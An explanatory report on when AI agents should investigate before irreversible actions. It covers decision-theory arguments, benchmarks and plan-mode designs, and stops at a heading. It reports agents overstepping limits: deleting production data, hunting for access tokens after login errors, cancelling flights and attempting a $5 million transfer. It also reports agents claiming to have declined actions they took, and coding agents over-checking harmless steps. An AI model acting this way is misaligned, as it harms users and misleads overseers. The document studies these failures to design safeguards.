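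This works because the possible results of a glance overlap, and the viewer cannot tell exactly which evidence they have received. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that a real viewer might consider the middle of the three positions more likely. With suitably priced bets, the problem remains as long as the viewer gives each neighbouring position a probability above one quarter.

The other counterexample concerns people whose attitudes to risk violate standard expected utility theory. Many people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, but would also take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Suppose they can first learn whether the draw has landed in the 89 per cent where the two options in each pair pay the same. If it hasn't, both pairs leave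 them with the same choice between a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million. They cannot keep both of their original preferences, so they have a reason to avoid free information. Whether such preferences are rational is disputed.

Wheeler defends the traditional Bayesian view that in apparent exceptions, learning has a hidden drawback, which the agent should weigh like any other. A recommendation by Ahmed and Salow is more useful for designing AI agents than this dispute. They argue that the safe principle is to make one's action depend on the true answer to a question whenever that is free, even if one never learns the answer. In their example, a bettor programs a computer to bet according to a fact that only the computer can detect. Similarly, a cloud provider could have its server delete a volume only if no service is attached to it. The outcome would then depend on the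 server's records rather than the agent's beliefs about the volume.

Language models also fall short of Good's assumptions in a more ordinary way, by reacting badly to what they read. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images using tools such as a text reader and an object detector. They asked the agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. In 11.8 per cent of calls, a wrong answer became right, and in 9.9 per cent a right answer became wrong. The other 78.3 per cent made no difference to whether the answer was right.

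Some of this harm seems to come from trusting the tools too much. In a controlled test, Liu and colleagues showed the agent pictures containing a known object and inserted a false report that a detector had not found it. The agent then estimated the probability that the object was visible at 0.14 on average, compared with 0.99 after a true report. Telling the agent to be skeptical of reports that contradicted the picture raised the average only to 0.46.

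These results came from one open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, answering visual questions. They also cannot show whether a call that changed nothing at the time became useful several steps later. Still, they suggest that requiring an agent to check an unreliable source can lead to worse decisions as well as use extra resources. For example, a stale inventory that lists a live volume as unused could lead a hesitant agent to delete it.

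### Waiting when the choice cannot be taken back

Sometimes an agent can get more information just by waiting, without having to investigate. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) worked out what this means for irreversible decisions. In the standard example, a government can preserve a forest or clear it for farming. If it preserves the forest, it can still clear it later, but it can't bring the forest back after clearing it. Waiting keeps both options open until the government knows more about what the forest is worth. Economists call the value of the information gained by such a delay quasi-option value.

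Deciding whether to delete an old data archive has the same structure. Suppose deleting it saves $50 in storage this month and another $50 next month. There is a 10 per cent chance that an auditor will ask for it next month, in which case having it will be worth $600. Nobody will know until then whether the auditor will ask.

- **Deleting now** yields 50 + 50 = $100.
- **Keeping it for both months** yields 0.1 × 600 = $60.
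- **Waiting, then deciding** yields 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 50 = $105, because the owner keeps the archive if the auditor wants it and deletes it otherwise.

An owner who compared only the first two options would delete the archive today. Waiting is better by $5, even though nobody is likely to need the archive.

The $5 is the $45 gained by learning what the auditor wants minus the $40 cost of delay. Delay costs $40 because the best result would be $60 if the owner waited but learned nothing. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated that a firm should commit to an investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information the firm would gain by waiting. If this month's storage had cost $60, delay would have cost $50, more than the $45 gain, and the owner should have deleted the archive at once.

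Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the $45 component, which he calls option value, can never be negative. The mathematics is the same as in Good's theorem: a choice made after learning is at least as good on average as one made before. The result does not depend on any dislike of risk. But economists disagree about which quantity deserves the name. In *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, the OECD prefers to call the final $5 quasi-option value because it measures the gain over the best immediate commitment.

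The chapter emphasizes that waiting is only worthwhile if there is something to learn. If the auditor's decision would still be unknown next month, waiting until then would only add to the storage bill. By the same reasoning, making an agent pause for a minute before deleting is useless unless new information could emerge in that minute, such as when a person notices the pending deletion and cancels it.

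Few people have measured how large quasi-option value is. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty and the chance to learn justified conserving more forest. But these factors mattered considerably less than more basic questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The same may well be true of agents. If an organization underestimates the cost of losing its database by a factor of ten, that is a bigger mistake than ignoring the value of waiting.

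### When waiting does the damage

Waiting can sometimes close off options, though the argument for delay assumes that it keeps them open. As the OECD explains, money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, which favors waiting for better climate science. But the warming that occurs in the meantime may also be irreversible.

Agents can face the same problem on a smaller scale. When Railway holds a deleted volume for 48 hours, it can be restored only within that time. An agent that spent 49 hours investigating whether to restore it would make the loss permanent without taking any write action. A cautious agent could miss a payment deadline or let a web domain expire in the same way.

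Emergencies change the calculation more drastically. Suppose an intruder is copying customer records from the volume in the earlier example, and the only way to stop the leak is to wipe it. Wiping it still has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of damage, but doing nothing now costs $40,000. The expected result of wiping the volume immediately is still −$1,951, which is now far better than refusing.

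A perfect and instant check would still help. The agent would wipe the volume in the 98 per cent of cases where that was safe, and accept the $40,000 leak in the other 2 per cent. The expected result is:

0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 40,000 = −751

The check is therefore worth $1,200, much more than in the original example. But if the leak costs $500 a minute until the agent wipes the volume, a check that takes longer than about two and a half minutes costs more than it is worth.

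This example leaves the agent with only drastic options. In practice, it could often stop the leak without destroying anything by disconnecting the volume from the network, and then investigate. A compulsory investigation phase is much less dangerous in an emergency if it permits reversible actions. Exempting emergencies altogether would be risky because the agent would have to judge whether there was an emergency, and an agent that mistook a routine fault for one would skip the investigation when it most needed it.

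Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information about the forest would arrive whether or not anyone cleared it. But a company may be able to find out how customers will react to a new price only by charging it. A small trial is usually sensible then, such as charging the new price to a few customers first. A rule that treated the trial and the full launch alike would prevent the agent from gathering the information the rule was meant to make it seek.

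### A fixed rule or a judgement each time

If an agent knew the true probabilities and costs, it could work out the value of each check, and no fixed rule could improve on its choices. A rule can help only when the agent is wrong about those probabilities or costs. In the deletion example, an unnecessary check costs a dollar and skipping a needed one costs nearly $2,000, so a rule can easily save money overall even if it wastes a few checks.

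Suppose an agent makes 100,000 deletions, decides for itself whether to run the $2 query before each one, and skips it 99,000 times. It saves $198,000 compared with always running the query. That saving covers one $100,000 loss that a skipped query would have prevented, but not two. To do better than the rule, the agent must therefore let through fewer than one such loss per 50,000 skipped queries.

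It would be hard to know whether an agent had reached that standard. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it would take about 150,000 skipped queries without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that such disasters are rarer than 1 in 50,000. A new model, or the same model in a different company's systems, might have a different error rate, so the count would have to start again. A good record on ordinary tasks is poor evidence, since an agent can be well calibrated about 10 per cent risks and still be unable to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

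The cost of a rule also depends on how many actions it covers. Anthropic estimates that eight in every thousand calls are irreversible, so a $2 query before each of those would cost $16 per thousand calls. If the rule stopped 22 per cent of calls, as Waghmare and Sufi's approval rules did in their tests, the cost would be $440 per thousand. Both could be worthwhile for an agent with access to a production database, but probably neither would be for an agent that edits drafts.

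Judgement works better than a mandatory rule when mistakes are cheap to fix. If the company could restore the deleted volume from a snapshot for $20, the expected loss from deleting without the query would fall to 40 cents, and a compulsory $2 query would waste $1.60 on average. The query is also wasteful if the agent has just run it and nothing has changed, because a second run would add no information.

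There are also cases where the agent should forgo the action instead of relying on its judgement or a compulsory check. If the only reliable check takes an hour of an engineer's time, at $80, and deleting the volume would save only $50, the agent should keep the volume without investigating.

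## Can AI agents tell when they know too little to act?

A compulsory check can improve on an agent's own judgement only if that judgement is sometimes badly wrong. Researchers have tested agents' judgement with tasks in which the right move is to stop, ask a question or look something up first. They have also tried to improve it by giving agents a procedure for estimating how useful more information would be, or by rewarding them during training for gathering information.

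### Going ahead when something is wrong

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software, such as booking travel, managing files and transferring money. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. In one version, the agent should do the task. In the other, the detail gives it a reason to refuse or ask first, such as a missing parameter, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or two records that disagree. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25 per cent.

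Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 59.5 and 59.4 per cent, and the average was 45.7 per cent. Most failures came on tasks where the agent should have held back. The models were right 80.6 per cent of the time when they should have acted and 59.1 per cent when they should have held back. Only Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting. Models did best when they lacked a tool for the job and worst when two sources contradicted each other.

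The models were also no more cautious when the task would change something. In the versions with a problem, they objected to 63 per cent of tasks that called for a write action and 62 per cent of those that called only for a report. A gate that treats write actions differently would therefore add a distinction the models mostly don't make.

In 17.8 per cent of the runs with a problem, the agent failed harmlessly by holding back without telling the user why. In 19.7 per cent it went ahead without objecting, and in 2.6 per cent it acted and then claimed to have declined. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

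On tasks where the problem came to light only while the agent was working, 74 per cent of failures happened because the agent carried on after a tool result had shown it the problem. This is awkward for advocates of an investigation phase, because the agent already had the information and did not act on it, so more reading would not have helped. To prevent these failures, a gate would have had to compare the result with the planned action and block the action.

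The scores do not measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work, because half of the tasks contain a trap. An automated pipeline wrote the tasks, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94 of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. The models tested are also older than Claude Opus 5, the model that emptied the 22 tables. Liu and colleagues report that Claude models improved at holding back by 13 percentage points across generations and Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at holding back. But the only Gemini models they tested were a lighter "Flash" model and a later "Pro" model, so some of the 22-point gain may be due to model size rather than progress between generations.

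### Naming a risk and avoiding it

When Crane questioned the PocketOS agent, it could list what it should have checked. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this gap between what a model can say about a risk and what it does. They started from 328 recorded runs in which an agent had done something risky with simulated tools, and used each run for three tests:

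- **Knowledge.** The model read a short, general description, such as an agent deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered, and said whether this was risky. Every model passed more than 98 per cent of the time.
- **Identification.** The model read the full record of the run and answered the same question. The average pass rate was 78.2 per cent.
- **Execution.** The model took over the run just before the risky step. On average it continued safely in 13.3 per cent of cases, and no model exceeded 26 per cent.

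The execution figure makes agents look worse than they usually are, because the researchers chose situations in which an agent had already gone wrong. The knowledge figure makes them look better, because all 328 cases were risky and a model that called everything risky would have passed. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, but some 2026 models in AgentAbstain showed a similar gap, noticing a problem but carrying on.

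Tang and colleagues then added a verifier, a separate call to the same model that reviews each proposed action and sends back a critique if the action looks risky. Before each review, another call rewrites the run as a short general description, because models had judged such descriptions most accurately. The verifier raised the share of safe continuations from 14 to 69 per cent, averaged over eight models, while adding safety guidelines to the agent's prompt raised it only to 45 per cent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest of the eight, the verifier raised the share from 5 to 45 per cent.

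The verifier had no information that the agent lacked, so the gain came from making the review a separate step that the agent could not skip. This is good evidence for compulsory checks, but the scorer was also a language model and may miss the same errors as the verifier. The test also contained only risky situations, so the pass rates do not show how many safe actions the verifier would have blocked.

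### Settling on an assumption too early

Agents also make mistakes by settling on one reading of a request without checking it. In the *τ-Knowledge* benchmark (2026), agents serve simulated bank customers and have to search a large collection of policies and product descriptions. The best agent, using GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks. The paper attributes about 23 per cent of failures to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards, although other kinds of account had referral programs too. About another 4 per cent of failures came from believing the customer. In one task, the bank's system showed a dispute as still under review, but the customer said that all disputes had been approved, and many agents applied the credits without checking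 the system again.

These percentages are rough, because language models wrote the explanations of the failures and the 23 per cent combines two different faults. Extra reading was not enough by itself on this benchmark, where the best score was only 39.7 per cent even when the researchers gave the agents every document they needed. More searching brought no clear advantage either. Claude Opus 4.5 made 8.7 searches per task and GPT-5.2 made 18.5, with comparable success, so a rule that counted lookups would have favoured GPT-5.2 despite the similar results.

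Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for early settling inside the model. They ran an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that it could answer by searching for documents. At the fourth step of each run they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that the model computes internally while processing the text. They then compared the runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction:

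similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

A high similarity value means the runs have reached much the same internal state, which Mehta and Datta call representational commitment. When a question's runs had more similar internal states at step four, their lengths tended to vary less (a correlation of −0.35). The same pattern appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

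The measure can show that an agent has settled on an answer, but not whether the answer is right. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be chance. The measure also cannot show that the agent settled too soon, because the researchers did not observe an agent passing over evidence that should have changed its course. Much of the pattern arises simply because runs that retrieve the same text tend to have similar internal states. The correlation disappeared when Mehta and Datta controlled for overlap in the text, and it was also absent among the harder half of the questions.

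The measure could still help a harness decide which questions need more investigation. From three partial runs, a monitor could rank a question that would produce erratic behavior above a stable one about 81 per cent of the time. Repeating a run is safe while the agent is only reading, so this could be done during an investigation phase. But a gate that let an agent act because its runs agreed would also allow errors the agent makes consistently, such as mistaking production for staging in every run.

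### Giving the agent a method

Instead of relying on an agent's sense of whether it knows enough, a developer can have it estimate the value of asking. Dong and colleagues turned the calculation from decision theory into a procedure that a language model can carry out before each question:

1. The model lists the possibilities it cannot yet tell apart, such as the diseases a patient might have, and gives each a probability.
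2. It works out the best action under those probabilities and how good the result would be on average.
3. For each question it might ask, it imagines that each possibility in turn is true and predicts the answer. This gives the probability of each answer.
4. For each possible answer, it pretends to have received it, estimates the probabilities again and finds the new best action.
5. It averages the results over the answers, then subtracts the result from step 2 and the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest positive value, or acts if there is none.

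Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online from a vague request. They compared it with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or asked until their confidence passed a threshold, and tuned those agents separately for each setting. The new method did at least as well as the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. It needed no tuning because it took the penalty for each question and the stakes of a mistake as inputs. For instance, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

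The exceptions came when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the combined animal and diagnosis game with Gemini, the method scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best rival when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. At a penalty of 0.20, it overestimated the value of the answers and scored −0.96, worse than the zero it would have earned by never asking. The calculation also depends on the models' probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals. An agent as overconfident as the one in the deletion example will therefore decide not to check, even if it follows all five steps correctly.

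*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the possibility that the user will correct the agent after it acts, which Dong and colleagues left out. If correcting the agent takes little effort, acting at once may be the quickest way to find out what the user wants. The agent therefore compares the value of asking first with the value of acting, being corrected and acting again. It also writes its own guesses about what the user wants, whereas Dong and colleagues used a fixed list.

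The method did well in simulated kitchen tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama 3.1 70B and some examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a second test, the agent answered ambiguous questions. When users could correct its answers, this was the only method for which the total number of questions and corrections fell over time.

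Relying on later corrections is sensible when an agent drafts an answer, but not when it deletes something, because a correction would come too late to prevent serious damage. An agent using this method would first have to recognize that an action was irreversible, which again depends on classifying its tools. Ordinary reasoning models did not solve this problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini above its "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

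### Asking about the facts that matter

An agent can ask plenty of questions and still miss the important ones. To detect this, researchers need to know how much each missing fact is worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compute this. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and an operator, usually simulated, knows several facts that are missing from both.

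Because these are mathematical planning problems, a solver can find the best plan with or without any given fact. Each plan gets a loss: 0 if it is the best possible, 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best, up to 1. The worth of a fact is then:

worth = min over all plans x of max(loss of x if the fact is false, loss of x if it is true)

For each plan, the solver takes the larger of the two possible losses, then picks the plan where that loss is smallest. If the same plan is best whether the fact is true or false, the fact is worth 0 and the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The formula doesn't use probabilities, so an agent's overconfidence cannot distort it.

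In one task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door. The records show that vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. Learning this is worth 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records. If the agent plans for the earlier deadline and it doesn't apply, the plan is about 35 per cent longer than necessary. If the agent ignores the earlier deadline and it does apply, the plan fails. Once the agent knows the other hidden facts, learning the deadline is worth only 0.007. By contrast, learning about a 25-minute limit on each ride is worth nothing by itself, but 0.141 when the agent knows everything else.

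Many important facts have a "twin", a fact of the same kind, about something else, that doesn't change the best plan. Here the twin is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds as important as the deadline for vehicle 1 but is worth 0 in both calculations. An agent that works out what its plan depends on should learn the important facts far more often than the twins, while one that asks about everything should learn both equally often.

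The researchers told each agent that its first plan would be carried out, so it should ask before planning.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan, facts hidden | Loss of plan, all facts given | Important facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
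| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, 58 per cent of its first plans were impossible to carry out. On 17 of the largest tasks, it asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37 per cent of the important facts and 39 per cent of their unimportant twins, so it did no better at finding what mattered than if it had asked indiscriminately. An investigation phase that let the agent choose its own questions would have the same weakness.

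The tasks are harder than real life in one respect, because the simulated operator answers only questions about specific things. An agent cannot ask "Any other constraints?", which a human colleague would probably answer. Each model also attempted each task only once. But the researchers based the operator on 79 sessions with human volunteers, and those sessions cast doubt on acting first and waiting for a correction. When volunteers replied to a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with only 7 per cent for an ordinary simulated user.

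### Training agents to look first

Developers often train agents by rewarding them for finishing the task. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the agent gets no direct credit for asking a good question. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied the effect of this on a small medical model, MedGemma 4B, in simulated cases. The model could ask about a patient's symptoms and test results before choosing what to do, but it lost 0.03 points for each question.

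Training on outcomes alone often raised the average score while teaching the model to decide too soon, sometimes after a single question. Murphy and Saenz then also rewarded the model for each answer it received, in proportion to how much the answer reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the diagnosis task this improved scores on new cases in all three training runs. A third version split training into two phases, and in the first the model could ask questions but not decide.

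In one emergency case, the ideal procedure was to ask four questions and then start emergency treatment. The model trained on outcomes decided after one question. The model given credit for information chose correctly after four, and the model trained in two phases chose correctly after eight. At its best point in training, the two-phase model did better than the others on high-risk patients, but it asked too many questions about mild cases and had lost its advantage by the end of training. This comparison is very weak evidence because the test set contained only two high-risk patients.

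Another experiment by Murphy and Saenz bears more directly on whether to trust a model's judgement. They first taught a model to gather information carefully by showing it good examples, then trained it further on outcomes. Its average score rose because it asked fewer questions, but it did worse on high-risk patients, which a developer who watched only the average would have missed.

Other training methods also reward individual steps. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards an agent for reading a piece of evidence according to how much more probable the evidence makes the correct answer. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a step according to how much the response to it changes what the agent does next. This comes close to penalizing checks done only as a formality, since a check that cannot change the next action earns no reward. But *InfoPO* would presumably also have rewarded the PocketOS agent's search for a token,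 which changed its next action. Agents can also learn to game such rewards.

Coding agents seem to check harmless steps too much, yet they can fail to check whether a destructive action, such as deleting a disk, is justified. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) examined moments when modest and excessive checking would lead to the same result. At selected moments of this kind, models chose the excessive option in up to 91 per cent of their decisions to test, check or submit. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes agents that reach a dead end and keep trying, sometimes by taking unauthorized actions, and attributes this to training that rewards completion. The PocketOS agent, which met a login error and went looking for a token, fits that description.

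A developer can also train a separate program to decide which checks are worthwhile. Liu and colleagues built one for agents that answer questions about images. It is a simple classifier that reads the record so far and either runs or skips each proposed lookup. With Qwen3-VL-30B, it cut lookups from 2.73 to 1.02 per question and the amount of text processed by about a third, with no loss of accuracy. It was trained on past lookups, each counted as useful only if it had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Training a classifier this way would be dangerous if it decided which checks to run before a deletion. A safety check that finds a problem once in 50 times leaves the decision unchanged the other 49, so most of its record would teach the classifier to skip it.

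Few researchers have trained agents directly to avoid destructive actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of teaching small models about their tools from negative examples. According to the paper, earlier work penalized other kinds of learning agents for making states unreachable, whereas research on language models has mostly tested whether they avoid destructive actions.

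### Is better judgement making the rule unnecessary?

AI agents have not yet been shown to recognise reliably enough when they know too little to take an action that could cause a large and permanent loss. In the earlier deletion example, an agent's own judgement would be better than a mandatory-investigation rule only if it allowed fewer than one disaster per 50,000 skipped queries. None of these tests is nearly large enough to show that an agent meets that standard. The tests also use deliberately hard cases, so their failure rates, often 40 per cent or more, do not show how far agents fall short of it in normal use.

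The same evidence is a reason to doubt rules that merely tell the agent to investigate. Agents read about problems and carried on, and they used their questions on facts that made no difference. A rule is more likely to work when its designer already knows which fact determines whether the agent should act, such as which service is using a volume or whether an address belongs to the live database. The software can then check that fact and block the action if the check fails, without relying on the agent's judgement.

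Designers cannot write such a check for a fact that only a customer knows. In that case, the harness can require the agent to ask before it acts, but the agent still has to choose what to ask.

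## How do plan-then-act systems separate looking from acting?

Several coding tools have a built-in investigation phase called "plan mode", which builds on two older designs. A database migration, which changes how a live database stores its data, shows how the three designs differ.

Suppose a company keeps each customer's postal address in a single text column and wants separate columns for street, city and postcode. The agent has to create the new columns, copy the addresses into them and delete the old column. A nightly billing program still reads the old column, and nobody has told the agent.

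### One migration, three designs

ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model write a short thought before each action in a loop. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes most of today's agent frameworks as this loop with tools attached. In the migration, the agent might add the columns, copy the addresses, notice that 300 foreign ones did not split properly, fix them and delete the old column. It handles the foreign addresses well because it sees each result before choosing the next action. But the loop treats the deletion like any other step, so the agent finds the billing program only if it happens to check what else uses the column.

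In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes out every step before taking the first. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. The strictest never revises the plan, while another updates the remaining steps after each result. A plan to delete an old database column can first include a search for programs that use it. But unless the plan includes a step for handling a match, a strict executor will delete the column even after finding a billing program that uses it.

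In plan mode, the agent reads in a ReAct loop and acts from a written plan. It explores, asks the user questions and writes the plan, and the harness unlocks the remaining tools when the user approves the plan. The agent can therefore discover the billing program before it writes the plan, and include a step to update that program before the deletion. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, suggest asking Google's coding agent to "research how to migrate this database".

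### What an agent can do in plan mode

Claude Code (Anthropic's documentation), Gemini CLI (Google's *Plan Mode*), CoCo Desktop (Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*) and the coding assistant Continue (*What is Plan mode?*) each have a plan mode. These modes differ most on shell commands, the text commands that run programs on a computer.

| Product | Shell commands while planning | Other tools while planning | What ends the phase |
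|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | By default, a second model approves or blocks each one | Reads files but cannot edit source code | The user approves the plan or switches mode |
| Gemini CLI | None, unless the user adds a rule | Reads files and, with confirmation, database structures; writes only plan files | The user approves the plan, switches mode or tells the agent to stop planning |
| CoCo Desktop | Read-only ones, such as listing files | Reads files and runs SELECT, SHOW and DESCRIBE queries | The user clicks "Build" or switches mode |
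| Continue | None | Reads files and uses every connected MCP tool | The user switches to agent mode |

Each of these rules has a shortcoming that matters for the migration. Gemini CLI's default stops the agent from running a harmless command that lists pending migrations. CoCo Desktop lets the agent count the foreign addresses with a SELECT query, but such a query can also call a function that writes data, as Waghmare and Sufi warned. Continue blocks shell commands but leaves all connected tools available, so an agent with a tool that runs any database command could delete the column while still planning. Claude Code's second model would have to recognize that a command like `prisma migrate diff`, which emptied 22 tables, can do more than compare two structures.

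In Claude Code's plan mode, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only list if the second model is unavailable or the user has turned off its review of planning commands. If the user started a terminal session with the option to bypass permissions, almost no command needs approval and the harness doesn't block edits, so plan mode is little more than an instruction to the model.

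Claude Code's plan mode used to rely on reminders for all users, according to Armin Ronacher, a programmer who examined it for *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025). Ronacher had assumed that the tools became read-only, but found that the editing tools were still available and that the harness repeatedly instructed the model not to use them. A buyer therefore can't assume from the label "plan mode" that a product will block edits if the model ignores those instructions.

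A strict planning phase can also last too long. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that sometimes failed to leave plan mode and stayed read-only until a person intervened. Its designers moved planning to a separate agent and let the main agent keep access to every tool throughout. The main agent no longer gets stuck, but it can now write before it has a plan.

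### Looking that changes the system

Plan mode assumes that an agent can learn what it needs by reading. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, use a broader idea from cognitive science. An action is pragmatic if it advances the task and epistemic if it improves the evidence for a later choice. Twisting one face of a Rubik's Cube is pragmatic, while turning the whole cube over to see the hidden side is epistemic. They divide epistemic actions into three kinds, which in the migration could be:

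- acquiring missing evidence, by searching the code for programs that read the old column
- transforming evidence the agent already has, by sorting the addresses by format so that the foreign ones stand out
- probing a system to see how it responds, by migrating a copy of the database and running the billing program on it

A read-only phase lets the agent gather and transform evidence but rules out most probing, since even making a copy is a write action. Snowflake blocks builds during planning and recommends agent mode for running tests. This caution makes sense on a live system. An administrator could find out who uses a column by renaming it for ten minutes and waiting for complaints, but that would break any program that read the column in that time. It would also miss programs that weren't running then, such as a billing program that only runs at night.

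Probing a disposable copy is much safer, and it could reveal that the billing program depends on the old column even if the code search had missed it. A harness could allow writes only to the copy. Telling the agent to choose the most valuable check is no substitute for such a harness because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the agent can choose only among the actions its tools offer.

Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, made probing a regular part of an agent's work. Their system, InfoSeeker, repeats a cycle:

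1. The model lists actions that would test its assumptions, and the harness carries them out.
2. The model summarizes what it learned.
3. It writes a plan for the task, and the harness carries that out too.
4. If the task is unfinished, the results go into the next round.

In one simulated task, a robot arm's controller adds a fixed error to every command. InfoSeeker moves the arm to a few positions, works out the error from where the arm ends up, and corrects for it in the plan. With Gemini Flash 2.0, InfoSeeker succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, against 6 per cent for the best rival method. The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from this comparison, its best result. With GPT-4o on the same task, the figures were 22 and 12 per cent.

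The overall results still favor a separate step for looking. Fang and Ke tested two models in each of six settings where something was hidden or behaved unexpectedly. InfoSeeker beat every rival in 10 of the 12 combinations. On a block-stacking task, they told the rival methods that the environment was uncertain, but the best of them reached 28 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for InfoSeeker. The warning was evidently not enough to make the other agents investigate. InfoSeeker had little or no advantage when everything worked as expected.

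These were small, hand-built simulations with models that are now old. An agent can move a simulated arm to the wrong place and try again without doing any damage, but an agent that tested its assumptions about a production database this way could cause the loss the investigation was supposed to prevent.

### Does planning first improve the result?

Most measurements of planning come from coding tasks and show how often the agent finishes the job, not how often it avoids irreversible harm. The gains from simply asking for a plan are small. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, had two open models write a plan before repairing bugs from a standard set of 500. In two harnesses, this raised the success rate by 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points, or 9 to 12 more repairs. Chance could explain some of a difference this small.

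What a plan contains seems to matter more than having one. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The standard plan tells the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, but removing a single phase could do more harm than removing the whole plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved results.

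More investigation at the start did not always help. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer problems when its instructions added a first step of running the project's existing tests, probably because the long test output distracted it from finding the bug. In some other cases, an agent following the standard plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept adjusting its fix to pass that test. The same model without a plan skipped the test and fixed the bug. So a mandatory check can make the result worse if the agent does it badly and trusts the answer.

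Afoud and Wu found a much larger loss in a pilot study. They gave a small language model questions that required four linked facts, such as one asking for the name of the son of a navigator who explored a particular coast. An agent with automatic checks on each answer, but no planner, was right in eight of ten runs. Adding a planner that split the question into subtasks reduced this to one of ten.

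The traces suggest two reasons. The agent had 12 steps, so a plan with four subtasks left three steps for each, just enough to search, read and answer once. Mistakes also spread from one subtask to the next. In one run, the agent named the wrong navigator in the second subtask. In the third, it treated that person's name as a region and asked who had explored its east coast, so it named the wrong explorer too. Every result passed its check because it was the right type of answer and appeared in the documents, but no check compared the subtasks with one another.

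Afoud and Wu designed such a verifier but did not build it, so nobody knows whether it would have made planning worthwhile. The ten runs covered only five questions, and the search tool found only about two-thirds of the passages the agent needed. In informal trials with larger models, planning helped agents that had no checks. The size of the loss may therefore be specific to this setup, but the same kind of failure can happen elsewhere. For example, an agent could copy every address correctly and delete the right column, passing a check at each step, and still break the billing program.

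### Approval without reading

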